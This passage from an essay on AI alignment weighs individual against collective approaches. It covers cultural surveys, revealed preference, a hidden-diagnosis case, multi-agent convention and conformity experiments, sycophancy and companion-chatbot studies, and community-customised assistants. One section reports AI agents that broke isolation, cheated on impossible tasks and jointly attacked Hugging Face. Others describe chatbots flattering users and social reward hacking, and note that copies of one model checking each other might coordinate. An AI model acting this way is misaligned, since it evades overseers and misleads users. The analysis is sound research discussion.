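- Steerability means that a prompt can reliably make a model represent a particular culture. The models responded erratically.

Khan and colleagues also re-examined a finding that GPT-4o valued the lives of people from some countries above others. The earlier researchers had made the model choose between two options. When Khan and colleagues added the option of regarding both equally, the model usually chose it.

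People's answers also depend on wording, so unstable answers alone don't prove that a model has no values. But if the order or format of the options can move a model's score from one side of a scale to the other, a developer can't use that score to predict how the model will advise a user whose family disagrees with her. The developer would need to test the advice itself, with many versions of the same problem.

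### What behaviour leaves open

Developers could watch what people do instead of relying on the surveys. According to Smart and colleagues, alignment researchers have mostly adopted this idea from the economic theory of revealed preference, which holds that observers can infer people's goals from their choices. In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) uses anthropology to argue that the same behaviour can fit too many values for this to work.

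Her simplest example comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A rapid movement of one eyelid could be a twitch, a wink, or a parody of another person's wink. A camera would record the same movement each time. To tell the three apart, an observer has to know what the person intended and what a wink means to the people present.

The anthropologist Clifford Geertz used the same idea to explain betting at cockfights in Bali. A man would sometimes stake a large part of a year's income, at even odds, on a visibly weaker bird. A program that inferred preferences from bets would conclude that he was a poor judge of birds or enjoyed losing. Geertz thought the man bet to show whose side he was on and protect his standing, and that the money was secondary.

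Timing can also carry meaning. The French sociologist Marcel Mauss observed that people who receive a gift are expected to give something back, but only later. Suppose a neighbour brings a woman a cake, and her AI assistant, having learned from data that people repay gifts, immediately sends him £20. The assistant has followed the pattern, but it has treated a friendly gesture as a sale.

Alignment researchers already knew that a program can't work out a person's goals from her behaviour without assumptions about her beliefs and planning. Schmer-Galunder's examples suggest that the program also needs to know what an action means to the people around her. An individualist can reply that the man at the cockfight has his reasons in his own head, and that a program could ask him. This is true of his loyalty, but a losing bet expresses loyalty only because the others present will take it that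 way. Someone who knew his feelings perfectly but not the customs of the cockfight couldn't tell which bet he would want to make.

Schmer-Galunder goes further and argues that putting values on a common scale always distorts them, and that turning them into targets for a machine always damages them. Her examples don't establish this. Geertz worked out what the bets meant by watching and talking to people over a long period, and a program that used more than bets might work out some of this too. She is more persuasive about friendship. Someone who sees her friends only because it improves her well-being score has lost part of what made friendship worth having. But an assistant that declines to compare values still has to choose a response when a user asks for help.

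### A daughter's request

Suppose a hospital tells a woman that her mother has terminal cancer, and the mother doesn't know. The woman explains this to her AI assistant and asks it to help her write a convincing story to tell her mother about a stomach ulcer. Her brothers agree that this would be kindest. What the assistant should do depends on what its developers aligned it to.

| What the assistant follows | What it does | What it needs to know |
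|---|---|---|
| The daughter's preference | Writes the story | What the daughter wants, and perhaps whether she would still want it after thinking it over |
| The mother's estimated preference | Helps only if the mother probably wouldn't want to be told | What she has said or done that bears on how much she would want to know |
| The family's norm | Helps if the family normally keeps such news from the sick | Who counts as family, what they have done before, and whether the mother accepts it |
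| The norms of a medical role | Declines to write the story, and suggests that a doctor ask the mother how much she wants to know | Which country's rules apply, and what the mother has already told her doctors |

The daughter's preference is the easiest to follow because she is the one typing, but it is the worst guide to what her mother values. The mother isn't a user, so she will never rate the answer. If she believes the story, she may agree to a painful treatment she would otherwise have refused, or put off seeing her sister until it is too late.

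An assistant estimating the mother's preference might start from her background. In 1995 Leslie Blackhall and colleagues published a survey of 800 older people in Los Angeles, 200 from each of four groups. They asked whether doctors should tell a patient that she has metastatic cancer. The share who said yes was 87% among European Americans, 88% among African Americans, 65% among Mexican Americans and 47% among Korean Americans. The groups differ widely, but the differences are almost useless for deciding about one Korean American woman, because a program that assumed such women wouldn't want to know would be wrong nearly half the time.

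So the assistant needs evidence about this particular mother, but it has only the daughter's account. Suppose that ten years ago the mother helped hide her husband's cancer from him. She may have thought this was right and hope for the same treatment herself. Or she may have gone along with his brothers and regretted it ever since. Her behaviour would look the same in both cases, just as a twitch and a wink look the same.

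The same uncertainty affects the family's norm. If the relatives have always concealed such illnesses, an observer can see that the family has a rule, but not whether the dying relatives would have agreed to it. The daughter's brothers can report what the family does, but they aren't the ones the illness will be hidden from. Confucian role ethics wouldn't settle the matter either, since it holds that a good child sometimes has to oppose her family.

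Medical norms give the mother more protection, but they vary by time and place. In 1961 Donald Oken reported that about 90% of the doctors he surveyed at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. In a similar survey published by Dennis Novack and colleagues in 1979, 97% preferred to tell them. A system that had learned the norms of American medicine in 1961 would have helped the daughter. China's Civil Code today requires doctors to explain a patient's condition to the patient, or to close relatives if telling the patient would be inappropriate. An assistant that talks only to the daughter isn't the mother's doctor, so its developers would have to decide how much of a doctor's role it should take on.

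A doctor can find out what the mother wants to know without first telling her the news. In 1993 the bioethicist Benjamin Freedman described an approach he called offering truth, in which the doctor asks the patient how much she wants to know about her illness and whom else the doctor should talk to. She might ask to hear everything, or she might say, "Tell my daughter. I'd rather not hear the details." An individualist can see the second answer as the mother's own preference, and a relational thinker can see it as a decision to let her family carry part of the burden. Both would want the assistant to respect it, so helping the daughter arrange such a conversation seems better than writing the story or insisting that the mother hear everything.

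Asking won't always work, because what each woman wants may depend on what she thinks the other wants. When the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss studied how people in American hospitals dealt with dying patients in the 1960s, they often found what they called mutual pretence, in which the patient and those around her all knew she was dying but acted as if she weren't. The mother may have guessed the truth weeks ago and be keeping quiet to spare her daughter, just as her daughter is doing for her. If the assistant asked each of them in private, both might sincerely say they preferred silence, though each might very much want to talk if she knew the other could bear it.

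In that situation, nobody could learn what the daughter should do from her mind alone, however well they knew it. Someone who knew what both women felt, and what each believed about the other, would know what had gone wrong without supposing that the family has a mind with values of its own. But an assistant that models only its user would help her keep up a pretence that neither woman wants.

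## Is it enough to align each system by itself?

Suppose the dying mother has an AI assistant too. It helps her write cheerful messages that hide what she has guessed, while her daughter's assistant writes similar ones that hide the diagnosis. Each program does what its user asks and might pass every test its developers ran on it alone, but together they help prevent a conversation that both women want.

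Developers mostly test AI systems one at a time. This is enough if systems that behave well individually also behave well when many of them act together. Anyone checking this has to decide first what counts as one system.

### What one AI is

Pando is a grove of about 47,000 aspen trunks in Utah, all genetically identical and all growing from one root system. If someone cuts down one trunk, the others stay standing, so for some purposes each trunk is a separate tree. For other purposes the whole grove is one organism, weighing 6,600 tons by some estimates. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit, in *The Pando Problem* (2025), argues that AI systems are more like this grove than like people. Someone who talks to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, could be talking to any of several things:

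- The conversation is one candidate. It develops its own tone and history, and ends when the user closes it.
- The weights are the numbers that training produced. The same weights can run thousands of conversations at once.
- The model family includes successive versions that keep the same name and roughly the same personality.
- The character is the personality that training gave the model. The same weights could play a different character, and developers could probably train other weights to play this one.
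- All of today's leading models together might count as one loosely coordinated whole, because companies train them in similar ways on similar data.

A person's body, memory and character nearly always go together, so we don't need to specify which of them we mean when we say that someone climbed a mountain. With AI, what "aligning a system" means depends on whether the system is the weights or a single conversation. Retraining the weights changes every later conversation. But a conversation can go wrong while the weights stay the same, for example because another program has filled it with misleading text.

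The answer also matters for safety methods that make one AI check another. Kulveit suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making the hands fence. A real fight is hard because the same brain plans both sides. Two copies of one model might have a similar problem. Like the trading program and its near-copy at a rival firm, they might even coordinate without exchanging messages. Kulveit offers this as an intuition and doesn't test it.

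*The Artificial Self*, a paper on AI identity, finds that different models tend towards different ideas of what they are, and that people's expectations can influence these ideas even through seemingly unrelated conversations. The right unit for questions of welfare might be different. *One reason why we might be especially uncertain about AI* describes the view that any welfare a chatbot has belongs to the underlying model, and compares it with the philosopher Jonathan Birch's idea of one conscious subject behind all the characters. Someone could accept that view and still test running copies separately, since they can do different things. The experiments below treat each running copy, with its own instructions and memory, as one agent.

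### Agreeing on a letter

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of agents play a naming game. The study appeared in *Science Advances* in 2025.

1. A group usually had 24 agents, all running on the same model. The researchers' program picked two of them at random.
2. Each chose a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and if they differed, both lost 50.
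3. Each agent then learned what its partner had chosen. It could remember its last five games, but its instructions didn't mention that it belonged to a group.
4. The program picked another pair, and play continued.

Agents running on each of the four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama) came to agree on a single letter, although nobody had told them to seek agreement beyond each pair. Groups of 200 agreed as well.

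Groups settled on some letters much more often than others. To find out why, Flint Ashery and colleagues cut the list to two letters, Q and M. Agents with no memory of earlier games chose each letter about half the time, but the groups still favoured one.

The cause was how agents reacted to their first few games. In 10,000 first choices, a Llama 3.1 agent picked M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with chance. In its second game, it nearly always kept a letter that had matched and dropped one that hadn't, which favoured neither letter. In its third game, it picked M 56% of the time. After playing M against Q and then Q against M, it returned to M in 85% of cases. With the letters reversed, it returned to Q in only 45%.

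So the agent had a leaning that only certain experiences brought out. This supports the individualist view more than the phrase "collective bias" suggests, because a tester could find the leaning by giving one agent an invented memory, without running a group. But the tester would have to know which memories to try, and the obvious test, asking a fresh agent to choose, doesn't reveal the leaning.

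In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) measured how a model responds to every possible history of play with two words, then used these measurements to simulate groups of different sizes. The simulations closely matched games between real agents. A Llama agent choosing between "straight" and "gay" leaned towards "straight" on its own, but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". With "her" and "his", four models had nearly the same leanings individually, yet for two of the models, groups settled on "her", and for the other two, groups settled on "his".

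Larger groups were also more predictable. Beyond a certain size, a group that reached agreement always chose the same word. That size was two agents for one combination of model and word pair, and about 10,000 for another combination. A developer who tested a handful of agents could therefore get the opposite result from one who tested a hundred, even with identical agents.

### How a group gets stuck

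Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how easily a few agents could overturn an established letter. Once a group had settled on one letter, they added agents that always played the other. In a similar experiment with people, a committed minority of about 25% was enough to change the convention. With the AI agents, the share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. The 2% figure came from groups of 48, where it amounts to one agent.

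Letters are harmless, but agents can follow one another on more serious matters. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, ran groups of 50 agents on nine models, with 100 pairs of opposing opinions. At each step, one agent saw a list of what all the others supported and chose a side. It had no memory and didn't see its own earlier choice. One formula fitted the choices of almost every model on almost every pair:

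P(A) = ½ × (1 + tanh(β(m + h)))

Here P(A) is the chance that the agent chooses opinion A, and m is the share of the other agents who support A minus the share who support B. The number h measures the model's own leaning towards A, and β measures how strongly it responds to the balance of opinion. The function tanh turns any number into a value between −1 and 1.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. An agent then chooses A 60% of the time when the others are evenly split, but only 6% of the time when 90% of them support B. A group that starts evenly divided will usually end up almost unanimous for A. But if it starts with 90% for B, it will probably settle at about 97% for B and stay there for a very long time, although every member leans towards A. With the same β, the group could escape only if each agent leaned towards A strongly enough to choose it more than about 74% of the time when opinion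 was evenly split.

De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned if it settles on the opposite side from the one it would reach after an even start. This definition is narrow and doesn't imply harm, since the pairs include choices as harmless as cats or dogs. Groups could become misaligned on more than 60% of the pairs with Google's Gemma 3 27B and about 30% with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. On other pairs, this never happened. For example, Gemma groups always settled on "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels", however they started.

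Temporarily adding agents to a group could have lasting effects on its opinions. On one question about gender policy, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50 and later removed them. The original 50 kept the new opinion. In a similar test on renewable energy, even 225 added agents caused no lasting change.

De Marzo and colleagues conclude that aligning individual agents "provides no guarantee of collective safety". However, β and h in their formula describe how a single agent responds to a stated majority. A developer could measure both by showing one agent invented lists of opinions, and could then predict which groups might get stuck.

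These measurements wouldn't show which opinion a particular group now holds. Someone has to look at the group to find out, since earlier events can lead two groups of identical agents in identical circumstances to hold opposite opinions, even if no agent remembers those events. Developers could retrain agents to pay less attention to majorities, but agents that ignored one another completely would never agree on a letter either.

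### Studying the agent and its situation together

Psychologists once argued about whether people's behaviour depends mainly on their character or on their situation. In *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) propose studying AI agents in terms of both. An agent's "person" is what training put into its weights, and its "situation" is its instructions, its memory and the other agents. Several of the researchers are mentioned above, including Baronchelli, who worked on both naming-game studies.

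Agents of this kind don't normally change their weights while they interact. What they learn from one another stays in the text they are currently processing, so a habit that appears in one group may vanish when an agent moves to another. Testing the weights alone would miss the habit, but evaluators who tested only the group might attribute it to the weights when the situation produced it.

Ferrarotti and colleagues therefore want benchmarks that separate the two influences. This is hard to do in ordinary experiments, because changing one member of a group changes what all the others see. But with AI groups, unlike human ones, researchers can replay an interaction from the same starting point with one agent altered. Ferrarotti and colleagues also suggest measuring how much the agents' outputs have in common, as a sign of shared norms. This would need careful controls, because two copies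 of one model will give similar answers even if they have never interacted.

One objection is that models trained in similar ways will all behave alike. The paper responds that groups of models have produced different conventions. Another objection is that agents still fail at simple tasks and often do worse in teams than alone. The paper responds that researchers need to know why teams fail, and that companies are already deploying them. Both replies are reasonable, but the paper sets out a research programme and contains no new experiment. It also says that person and situation both matter without saying how much each contributes, which is what individualists and collectivists disagree about.

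### One fault in 700 agents, or one fault in the group

The attack on Hugging Face is the most serious case so far in which this disagreement matters. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated it with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the attack to about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents.

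An individualist can say that each agent already had the fault. Many had tasks that were impossible as set, and they began looking for ways to cheat before they came across other agents. They also recognised that the attack was outside their tasks, but took part anyway. Nearly all were copies of two models, with about 95% running on one of them, so in Kulveit's terms most of the trunks grew from one root. If developers corrected that model's readiness to cheat, they would correct hundreds of agents at once.

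A collectivist can reply that the group did things no single agent would or could have done alone. METR found that agents together reached milestones they couldn't have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, adds in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that agents often pressed one another to make such sacrifices. She writes that in the cases of cheating publicly known six months earlier, single agents typically altered a test or looked up its answers. An agent working alone has nobody to make a sacrifice for, so no test of a single agent could have shown this conduct.

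The evidence is consistent with both readings. One researcher told METR that developers had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted requests from strangers. If so, some of the group's behavior came from a habit each agent already had. METR didn't investigate this. It also relied on AI agents to read most of the records, and warns that these readers may have exaggerated how well the attackers coordinated.

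A fault can also be too rare to show up in tests but likely to appear in a large group. Suppose one agent in 1,000 begins to misbehave without any encouragement. A developer who tests 100 agents separately has only about a 10% chance of seeing this, but the chance that at least one of 1,200 agents misbehaves is about 70%. If the others tend to follow, one may be enough to make many misbehave, so the damage would depend on the group even though the fault began in an individual agent.

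### The experiment that would decide

To separate these explanations, researchers could run the same model in several ways inside a sealed simulation, with the same tasks, time and computing power per agent.

1. Some agents work alone, on tasks that include impossible ones.
2. Others also work alone, but receive recorded messages from an earlier group. The messages never respond to anything the agent does.
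3. Others can communicate freely.
4. The researchers retrain the model until agents working alone stop misbehaving, and then repeat the other runs.

If agents misbehaved about as often alone as in groups, and the retraining fixed the problem in both settings, the individualist would be right in the simplest sense. If they misbehaved only after reading the recorded messages, the fault would still be in each agent, but developers would need social tests to find it. If agents passed both solitary tests but their groups still misbehaved after the retraining, the collectivist would have the strongest case.

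Researchers have come close to this comparison in experiments with letters and opinions. The usual test of an agent alone didn't predict the group's behaviour, but a fuller set of such tests did. Nobody seems to have published the comparison for agents that use tools and work on long tasks. METR's records can't provide it, because they come mostly from agents that had used the shared channel. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, but those that never found the channel aren't a fair control group, because the agents that found it usually had impossible tasks and the others may have had less reason to cheat.

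Developers also can't rely on controlling only the group. Isolation was a rule about the group, and it failed because individual agents worked around it. Until someone runs the fuller experiment, developers have reason to test agents alone, with invented companions, and in groups of realistic size.

Even that would leave out the mother's and daughter's assistants if different companies had built them. Each group in the naming-game and opinion experiments consisted of copies of one model, so the experiments provide no direct evidence about mixed groups. Neither company could test the pair without the other's cooperation, and someone would have to decide who arranges the test. Leibo and colleagues favour polycentric governance, which would divide such decisions among several authorities.

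## What each design can do to people

Even if developers could test any group of AI systems and be sure that the systems did what their designers intended, people would still disagree on moral grounds about what the designers should intend. A program that serves a woman's preferences may damage her relationships or her independence, and one that serves her community's norms may help the community control her.

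### Taking the user's side

Many people now ask chatbots for advice about quarrels. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined how often chatbots flatter these people and how the flattery affects them. They took 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had decided that every one of these writers was. When eleven models had to say whether the writer was in the wrong, they sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

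Cheng and colleagues report that, across their tests, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When the models were asked about harmful acts, such as putting a former supervisor's signature on a piece of work, they approved in 47% of the answers that took a clear position. Most answers did not take one. The models date from August 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

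Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply about it. The third, with 800 people, used real quarrels.

1. Each participant recalled a quarrel of her own, for example about leaving somebody out.
2. She discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. As Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in the first version of the paper, they had told some of the chatbots to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the others to treat them as the opposite.
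3. She rated how far she had been in the right, and how willing she was to apologise, put things right or change her own behaviour.

People who talked to the approving chatbot rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about 10% less willing to repair the quarrel. When the quarrels were imagined, willingness fell by 21% to 28%. In letters to the other person, 50% of participants who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. Yet people rated the approving answers as better and said they were more likely to come back for advice.

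The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from people who became more apologetic because a chatbot had scolded them. The researchers had asked for ambiguous quarrels in the third experiment, so some of those people may have had nothing to apologise for. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a neutral chatbot, and explain that people often took neutral answers as approval. The results show that a chatbot's verdict can sway people after one short conversation, but not how much worse a flattering chatbot is than no chatbot, or whether anyone later apologised.

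The ratings are the most worrying result for preference-based alignment, because a reward model trained on them would learn to flatter. The other person in the quarrel, like the dying mother, never rates the answers, and the approving answers were less likely to mention him. Telling users that they are talking to a machine probably wouldn't help much. In one experiment, participants trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it, but it swayed them just as much.

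### A month with a chatbot

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT over four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

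None of these assignments had a significant effect, although an early version of the paper reported some differences between voice and text. People who used the chatbot more did worse, whichever version they had. But they chose how much to use it, so heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether having one makes people lonelier on average.

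Another trial varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with the user. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that people's distress at separation from the model grew with repeated exposure. The odds that a participant would say goodbye to the model, which the researchers treated as a sign of attachment, were about twice as high after a month as after one conversation, but participants weren't randomly assigned to these two groups. Many participants also said goodbye to the models that most avoided relationships, so on average the relationship-seeking models received no more goodbyes than the others.

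The evidence that flattery sways people's judgement is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonely. If attachment does grow with use, though, the program is changing the preferences it is supposed to serve, a problem that no single rating can reveal.

### When a program helps to form the preference

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, point out that alignment methods usually treat a person's goals as fixed before she uses the system. A long relationship with an AI may change both what she wants and how she judges its answers. They use "socioaffective alignment" to mean aligning a system with human goals while taking into account how the person and the system influence each other.

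Suppose a woman values an evening with friends at 8, an evening with a companion program at 3 and an evening alone at 0. If the program helps her arrange an evening out, her friends cancel half the time and she spends the evening alone, so the average value is 4. The program could instead spend months encouraging her to prefer its company, until she values an evening with it at 9. If designers score each evening by what she wants at the time, the program scores highest by changing her preferences, and she will be satisfied because it manipulated her.

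Scoring every evening by her original preferences would remove this incentive, since an evening with the program would still count as 3. But it would also penalize changes she might welcome. For example, a shy man who learned to enjoy company would score badly by his original preferences. Micah Carroll and colleagues compared several such rules in 2024 and found that each either risked rewarding unwanted influence or made the system too cautious to be useful.

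Kirk and colleagues call the harmful kind of influence social reward hacking, in which an AI uses social cues to get longer conversations or better ratings in ways that harm the user's long-term well-being. Training can produce flattery without anyone intending it, and a company that profits from long conversations has little reason to remove it. Kirk and colleagues quote the head of Replika, a companion app, asking how anyone could fail to fall in love with something that is always there and never criticises them.

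They describe three choices that designers face: how to weigh a user's comfort now against her good later, how to tell her own decisions from the system's influence, and how to combine AI companionship with human company. They don't offer a formula to replace preferences. To make these choices, they rely on a psychological theory that everyone needs competence, autonomy and a sense of connection. For instance, a program might make help slightly harder to get so that the user keeps a skill she would otherwise lose.

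This proposal is relational about how preferences form, but it still judges the result by how well the individual user is doing, so a normative individualist can accept it without changing their view. Naidoo (2026), in *Ubuntu, generative AI and machine-mediated relationships in South Africa*, makes a criticism that is harder to express in terms of individual wellbeing. He argues that chatbots which listen and console accustom people to one-sided relationships, without the mutual recognition and shared vulnerability that Ubuntu requires. Someone could flourish by every measure Kirk and colleagues mention and still become less able to support people who need them.

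Naidoo also warns of a "relational apartheid" in which poorer people deal with machines while richer people deal with human beings. An individualist can object to that without appealing to Ubuntu, because each person sent to a machine gets something worse.

### Would better-informed preferences be enough?

An individualist could reply that the woman with the companion program may want its company only because she doesn't know what it has done to her. On this view, designers should aim for what she would want if she were fully informed and free from manipulation, which philosophers sometimes call her "laundered" preferences. Preferences would then remain the right target, and flattery and dependence would show that developers had measured them badly.

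Edelman and colleagues object that someone has to decide what counts as full information and which influences count as distortions. Preferences can't settle this, because the question is which preferences to trust. Designers might call it manipulation if the program persuades the woman to see less of her friends, but good advice if a friend persuades her to see less of the program. They need some view about what is good for her to treat the two cases differently.

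The objection is right about the ideal, but it is weaker against a modest version of the reply. Designers could show the woman how often the program agreed with her and how much less she has seen her friends since she began using it, then ask whether she wants to continue. They would still choose which facts to show her, but she could ask for others. The first version of the flattery study suggests that people may like flattery less once they recognize it. Nobody has established this, and learning that an adviser is a machine is not the same as learning that it flatters.

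Even perfect information might come too late. After five years with the program, the woman might read the whole record and sincerely say that she is glad. But by then the program has partly shaped her judgement, and information doesn't undo that. An individualist could ask her in advance what kinds of influence she would accept, as some people ask friends to stop them drinking. This protects her earlier self, but it can't show that her earlier self was wiser.

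A fully informed user might know exactly how much she had hurt the person she quarrelled with and still prefer not to apologise. His claim to an apology doesn't depend on her preferences. This counts against designing for one user at a time, but not against the view that individuals are what ultimately matters, because he is an individual too.

### An assistant that follows the community

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI systems that help people to flourish without imposing one picture of a good life. They distinguish guidance that users have authorised from goals that somebody else sets for them, and want "individual users and communities" to keep control over what a system aims at. Individual control can conflict with community control, because guidance that a community authorises may set goals for members who did not authorise it.

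Letting communities customize their assistants has benefits. A community that expects quarrelling neighbours to hear each other out could have its assistant ask about the other person before taking sides, which the flattering chatbots mostly failed to do. But customization can also restrict people.

Suppose a religious community adapts an open model for its members. A council of elders supplies the rules, and several hundred members rate sample answers. Men may ask the assistant anything, but when a woman asks about contraception, divorce or the courts, it tells her to speak to her husband or an elder.

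Perhaps 70% of the women approve. Most of them would never have asked these questions, so the restriction affects them little. Nearly all of the harm falls on the other 30%, which a count of opinions doesn't show. The assistant may also enforce the rule more strictly than people did. A midwife who supports the rule in public might quietly answer a frightened girl, but the assistant refuses every time and may keep a record of the question.

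The council may not be describing what members think. The political theorist Susan Moller Okin argued in the 1990s that the people who speak for a cultural group are mostly its older men, and that women may not share their view of its customs. Members can also misjudge one another's views. In 2020 Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues reported a study of 500 young married men in Riyadh. In private, 87% thought women should be allowed to work outside the home, but most of the men underestimated how many others agreed. Of the men whom the researchers then told the true figure, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the rest. A program that had learned the norm from public behaviour, or from what the men said about their neighbours, would have enforced a rule few of them believed in.

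Customs also change when people break them and nothing terrible happens. A written rule can slow this down. In 1939 the Santa Clara Pueblo, a Native American tribe in New Mexico, adopted an ordinance that excluded the children of women who married outsiders but admitted the children of men who did. Until then, the Pueblo had dealt with the few such families one by one.

An assistant could have a similar effect even if its developers kept updating it. After a year of refusals, its records would contain few questions from women about divorce, and a developer might take this as acceptance of the norm. The assistant would be helping to maintain the norm it follows, much as the companion program helped to create the preference it satisfied, so the norm's survival would be poor evidence of what the community wants.

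Responsibility can also become unclear. Suppose a pregnant woman asks the program about a severe headache and blurred vision, which can be signs of a dangerous condition. The program treats pregnancy as a matter for her husband, who is away, and she is gravely ill by the time she reaches a hospital. The elders say that they meant contraception, not emergencies. The developer says that it applied the community's rules, and the company behind the original model says that others had modified it. The members who rated answers each saw only a few. All of this may be true. Requiring a named person to approve each restriction, and a developer to be responsible for how the program applies it, would make it harder for everyone to blame someone else. A company that flatters its users can also deflect blame, by saying that it gave them what they rated highly.

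### Rights that no community can override

One safeguard is a minimum set of individual rights. The assistant could follow the community's customs in most things but always answer questions about a user's legal position, dangers to her health and where to find help. This would have protected the pregnant woman, and Gyekye's view that people have rights before any community recognises them would support it.

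How much the floor protects depends on where designers set it. If it covers only emergencies, a woman still can't learn how to get a divorce. If it gives women the right to ask whatever men may ask, it abolishes the restriction. Someone must also be able to enforce the floor. Julia Martinez, whose children the Santa Clara ordinance excluded, relied on a federal law that promised tribal members equal protection, but in 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled that this law did not let her sue the tribe in federal court.

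A person can accept a floor without accepting normative individualism. A collectivist can believe that a community has value of its own and still think it may not sacrifice a member's life or health. She only has to grant that individuals matter too, and sometimes matter more than the community. Metz's account supports a floor in another way, by basing rights on a person's capacity for communal relationships.

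The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka shows how an individualist could reach some of the collectivist's conclusions. In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), he argued that people need a culture because it gives them meaningful options to choose among. Minorities may therefore deserve protection against pressure from outsiders, but this doesn't generally justify restricting their own members. On his view, the community could have an assistant that uses its language and stories, but couldn't use it to keep women ignorant of the law.

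### The freedom to leave

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas argued in 1992 that a community may live by illiberal customs as long as its members are free to leave. Leaving seems easy with an AI system, because a woman who dislikes her community's assistant could use another one.

That works only if she has a phone that nobody else checks, and knows that the other assistant would answer. Leaving the community itself is much harder. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada rejected a claim by men whom a Hutterite colony in Manitoba had expelled after they changed their religion. They had agreed to own nothing individually, so they left without a share of the farm they had worked on. Okin later added that women often have the most reason to leave and the least education and money to do it with.

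A right of exit therefore can't replace the floor. To use it, a woman needs to find out about divorce, housing and work, and the assistant refuses to discuss those subjects with her.

Exit is the most individualist of the safeguards, because it treats membership as something each person can accept or refuse. Kukathas based it on individuals' freedom of association. A relational thinker has a reason to trust it less. If a woman's ties to her mother and sisters are part of who she is, leaving them means losing part of herself, so her staying is weak evidence that she accepts the rules. This would support giving her a say in how the assistant works, including a way to object without the elders learning her name. Relational accounts of autonomy like Oshana's also support this.

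### Several authorities over one assistant

The third safeguard is polycentric governance, which Laukkonen and colleagues and Leibo and colleagues both favour. In *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001), the legal scholar Ayelet Shachar proposed a similar arrangement for religious minorities, in which the group and the state share authority over matters such as marriage. The group might decide who counts as married, while the state controls how a couple divides their property. Neither could settle the whole matter alone, so each would have a reason to treat the people under it better.

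In the assistant's case, the council might control religious teaching and forms of address, a health authority the medical answers, and a legal aid service the answers about divorce. If one of them refused a woman, she could turn to another. This would also help with the problem of leaders, because the elders would no longer be the only people who say what the community needs.

This safeguard seems to need individualism the least of the three, since every authority could represent a group. But it protects the woman only if the authorities disagree in a way that helps her. If her family, the council and the national government all want to restrict what she can ask, adding more authorities that agree with them won't help. Martinez lived under both a tribe and a federal government, and the federal government left her claim for the tribe to decide.

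When the authorities disagree, the assistant needs a rule about whose instruction to follow. If it follows the council, the overlap between authorities achieves nothing. If it follows whichever authority lets a member have the answer, she has an individual right to ask, even if the designers call it something else. Someone who values the community for its own sake can accept the second rule, but only by granting that the community's claim gives way when it would keep a member from medical or legal help.
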